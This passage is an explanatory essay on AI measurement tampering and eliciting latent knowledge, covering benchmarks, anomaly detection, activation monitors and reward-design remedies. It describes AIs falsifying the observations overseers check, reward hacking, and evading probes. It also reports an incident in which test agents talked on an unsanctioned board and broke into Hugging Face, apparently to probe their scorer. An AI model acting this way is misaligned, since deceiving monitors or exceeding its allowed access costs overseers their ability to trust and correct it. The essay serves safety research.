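The SmartVault lacks even this protection, because its search procedure scores plans by the forecast video. A plan that breaks the robot arm loses no points unless the damage shows in the video or makes the later part of the forecast look worse.

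The threat of being shut down or modified could give an AI a stronger reason to keep its sensors working. Ring and Orseau consider agents whose code the environment can change, and argue that the reward-seeking agent then behaves much like one whose only aim is to survive. It keeps watching for threats while it fakes its reward. The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice because faking its observations would hide the threats, so it may first look for a safe state by hiding, removing the threats or negotiating. Overseers' power over the AI therefore makes it less likely to blind itself, but also gives it a reason to falsify only the observations that they check.

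The escape is therefore most likely to work while the AI still needs the shared equipment to do its job, and when people can learn everything from the readings that the AI does. An owner relying on it would do better to test the vault while the AI is still fending off thieves than afterwards. Even then, the AI might have a second camera and so not need the shared one.

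## Looking for tampering inside the model, and the evidence from real systems

Cameras, X-ray machines and robot arms all give the overseers information from the vault, and an AI that controls the vault may be able to alter that information on the way. The predictor is a file of numbers that the owners can run on their own computer, and it forecasts a plan's result before anything in the vault moves. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose looking for evidence of tampering inside the predictor.

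The proposal relies on the predictor representing the photograph on the lens when it forecasts what the camera will show. That representation may be nothing like the way the owners think about the room. The predictor might have one variable for what is at each point in space, while the owners think in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A reporter could convert the predictor's representation into the owners' terms by searching the points until it found the diamond.

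The owners then need only a yes or no answer to whether the diamond is still in the vault. If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works or detecting it with a sensor or experiment in the vault. Plans that fool the camera therefore have no advantage in the search.

A correct forecast is weaker evidence than it seems that a predictor represents the theft. A predictor that wrongly treated every theft as a failure would also forecast a diamond on camera for the photograph plan. The evidence is much stronger if the predictor gets many similar plans right, including ones in which the tape peels off and the camera shows an empty pedestal, because a predictor that left out the theft would get those wrong. A flawless fake gives the least assurance, since no later reading depends on whether the swap took place.

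### Why correct feedback is not enough

A predictor may represent the theft while its reporter conceals it. Training could produce the human simulator, which says what a person would believe, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that correct feedback cannot rule this out. They call an answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ honest if the agent itself thinks it the most probable, given what it observes, $o$:

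$$\Pr_A(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y=y' \mid o) \quad \text{for all } y'$$

The evaluator awards 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An honest agent and a simulator, which gives the evaluator's best guess, both get full marks while agent and evaluator know the right answers, like the two reporters in the SmartVault. Training based only on marks may therefore produce either. The two agents give different answers to questions that the evaluator gets wrong, such as whether a piece of code is correct when its flaw is too subtle for the engineer who checks it. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent with optimal marks is a simulator.

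The theorem makes ARC's worry more precise but adds little evidence for it. It does not give a probability that training will produce the simulator, and it assumes a training method that does not favor one agent over another when both score equally well. The theorem would not apply to a method that also examined the agent's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from such methods as future work.

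*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence how the model generalises. It conditions a language model on the quality of its oversight, which varies during training, in the hope that the deployed model will answer as an ideal evaluator would want. Nobody has an ideal evaluator to train with, so the model has to extrapolate beyond the quality of oversight it saw in training. That may work well in practice, but the theorem still rules out a guarantee.

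### The measurement-tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into an experiment on language models. Each example has several measurements and a true outcome. In the trusted part of the data, the measurements always agree with the true outcome. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all positive when the true outcome is negative. The detector has to pick out these fake positives without seeing the true outcomes for untrusted examples.

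They built four datasets:

| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description of a software vault's contents | A program removes the diamond and makes the vault look full |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | The AI in the story fools the auditor about its profits |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has three features | Unrelated instructions produced similar features |
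| Function correctness | Results of several test cases | A faulty function passes every test it faces |

The diamond set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives. The score is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen genuine positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

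Most of the techniques start with a model trained to predict the measurements, then fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. One probe learns to recognise failed tampering from cases where the measurements contradict each other, probably because something has interfered with some of them. It may then recognise successful tampering too, but only if successful tampering resembles failed tampering.

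Another technique removes the information that the detector should ignore. Let $z$ be the model's activations for an example, and let $n$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, that separates the average example with all measurements positive from the average example with at least one negative. The technique replaces $z$ with

$$z' = z - \langle z, n\rangle\, n$$

and trains a probe on the trusted examples. Since $z'$ no longer shows in any simple way whether the measurements look good, the probe has to find something else that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and this may be the truth.

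Roger and colleagues compared the techniques with two simple baselines, one that retrains the model on the trusted data alone and one that retrains it on all the measurements. They also trained a probe on the true answers to show how well a detector could do. Four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond data, but the paper contradicts itself about how well they did. According to its discussion, none came close to the probe trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, all four did. In the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, the baselines did better than the new techniques.

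Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores on function correctness mainly to the model, which predicted both the measurements and the truth poorly. If so, there was less latent knowledge for any technique to find. The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because people designed the discrepancies by hand and no AI learned to tamper with the measurements. An AI under pressure to evade a probe could avoid the patterns that exposed the hand-designed discrepancies.

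### Good readings for an unusual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different use of trusted data. Researchers would first explain *why* the predictor forecasts a diamond in cases where nobody has tampered. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a diamond, they would ask whether the same explanation still applies. Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe in case $x$. For a new case $x^*$, they want to know how much of the difference

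$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the causes that made $f$ vary in the trusted cases, and how much from something new.

This could catch a swap that no test of the replacement would reveal. A diamond usually looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms hold their arrangement against small disturbances. If a robber substitutes a copy that is perfect down to the last atom, the picture does not change, but that explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement has undergone an enormous disturbance that he engineered to leave no trace. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes sensor tampering as "weird" in this sense.

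The alarm's accuracy depends heavily on how detailed the explanation is. A very detailed explanation would include the habits of ordinary thieves, so a novel but honest defence would set off the alarm. A vague one, such as that the predictor expects diamond-like pixels, would also cover the photograph, so the alarm would stay silent. In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

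Other researchers have tried simple statistical versions. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" models. According to its *MAD research update*, the models answered as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and used an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were just recognising the names, so they used 16 names for each behaviour and kept the test names separate from the rest. This made detection harder on nearly every task.

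The detectors learned what the model's activations look like on easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to flag the Bob-like cases among hard questions. The best method averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

The detectors that scored best had also seen unlabelled examples of the test data. Detectors that had to catch the odd behaviour the first time it appeared did modestly worse. An owner with one diamond would also have to catch tampering the first time.

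Even a detector that scores 0.94 makes many errors. It might flag 80% of tampering plans and 10% of honest ones. If 10 plans in 1,000 involve tampering, it catches eight of them and also flags 99 honest plans. The owners can discard all 107 and still have 893 to choose from, but two of those involve tampering, and if these two produce the most convincing forecasts, the search will choose one of them.

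ARC has moved towards a more concrete goal: since 2025, as its *Competing with sampling* explains, it has tried to understand a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs. $N$ runs reveal little about behaviour that is far rarer than one in $N$, and a model might tamper more rarely than that. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as $N$ runs, its method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. With the computation needed for a million runs, for example, it could estimate a chance of one in 100 million. But these results are for networks with random weights, whereas a predictor's weights come from training.

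Christiano has returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks there is less than a 50% chance that finding explanations for what networks do will be about as feasible as training them was. He still expects explanations would let developers train a model on the causes of good readings, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently.

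He also writes that when a model fails, people have "no way to look at its activations" and tell that something has gone wrong. This seems too strong. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao trained versions of three small language models on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how others score its work. They then trained a monitor to distinguish the activations of models trained only on hacking examples from those of ordinary models, and tested it on models it had not seen, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples.

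The monitor generally reported more hacking in models trained on a larger share of hacking examples. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. For models trained on any hacking examples, the F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

But GPT-4o saw only the answers, so agreement with it shows that the monitor can find hacking a careful reader would also find, not hacking that reader would miss. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to the vault problem by using separate probes for whether a model considers an answer correct and whether it expects the answer to score well. A gap between the two would be informative even if the answer passed every outside check.

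No one has yet tested these detectors on an AI that is both very capable and trying to evade them. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that no single kind of detection, whether based on behaviour or on the model's internals, is robust enough against deception that adapts.

### Removing the incentive

Overseers would have less to detect if tampering brought the AI no benefit. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* looks for designs that achieve this however capable the agent becomes. In its main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and receives, at each step,

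$$R_t = \text{diamonds in the goal area} - \text{rocks in the goal area}$$

The grid in the paper has one diamond and three rocks, so an agent that doesn't tamper can get a reward of at most 1 per step. An agent that rewrote the reward program to reward rocks and penalize diamonds could get 3. One remedy is to make the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward program. That program gives −3 to a plan that ends with three rocks in the goal area, whatever the rewritten version would give.

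An intact program can still receive false inputs, as in the vault and delusion box examples. If the reward depends on a camera's count of the diamonds, putting a picture of diamonds in front of the lens raises the reward. An agent can have a reason to cause something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward, and the camera image lies on such a path.

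The reward could instead depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The reward function can then give no credit for an image of a picture that the agent put up. But somebody must specify which histories involve tampering, and the overseers cannot do so for plans they don't understand.

Or the reward could depend on what the agent *believes*. Suppose that it receives its own probability that the diamond is in the goal area, which we can call $D$. If it remembers its actions and updates its beliefs correctly, then averaging over everything it might observe after action $a$ gives

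$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[P(D \mid a, o)\big] = P(D \mid a)$$

Putting up a picture therefore doesn't increase the agent's reward. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the diamond is in the goal area, looking at its own picture doesn't change that estimate. It receives a reward of 0.1, whereas a camera-based reward would have given it 1.

This only works if the agent cannot gain reward by corrupting its own beliefs, so something other than the reward has to keep them accurate. The designers also have to find the belief about the diamond inside the agent and read it correctly, which is the ELK problem again. The analysis covers only agents that pursue the reward their designers chose. Friedl and colleagues show that training may produce an agent that pursues that reward in every training case but a different goal elsewhere.

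### The Hugging Face attack

AI agents now have the capability for serious tampering, which reinforcement-learning agents mostly lacked in 2021, according to that year's version of the reward-tampering paper. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

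METR thought the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. On this reading, the agents were investigating the instrument that measured them, which stops short of altering it.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On the 20th, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The attack was therefore detectable in practice, and the agents had left an enormous written record, but OpenAI took a week to connect them with the existing evidence.

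To learn why agents acted as they did, investigators usually read the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that models are not trained to explain themselves faithfully and may leave out or disguise what matters. They also cite earlier work which found that many written steps contribute little to the result. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that if developers penalise the bad behaviour they find, they may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty. If developers train against every case that the written reasoning exposes, the remaining tampering will tend to be the kind that the reasoning doesn't expose.

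Known cases of tampering are only the ones that were detected, so counting them cannot show how much tampering goes undetected. If overseers detect a fraction $p$ of all cases and know of $C$, the true number is about $C/p$. With ten known cases, the total would be about 11 if $p$ is 90% and 1,000 if $p$ is 1%.

Planting tampering and seeing how much of it a detector catches gives an estimate of $p$, but only for the kinds of tampering people can think of. Comparing the results of two separate monitors could also help. Suppose one finds 20 real cases, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first monitor has found two thirds of the second one's cases, so if the monitors are independent, it has found about two thirds of all cases. That puts the total at about 30, including about five that neither monitor found. But monitors that rely on the same logs, or on the same written reasoning,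 would miss the same cases, and the estimate would then be too low.
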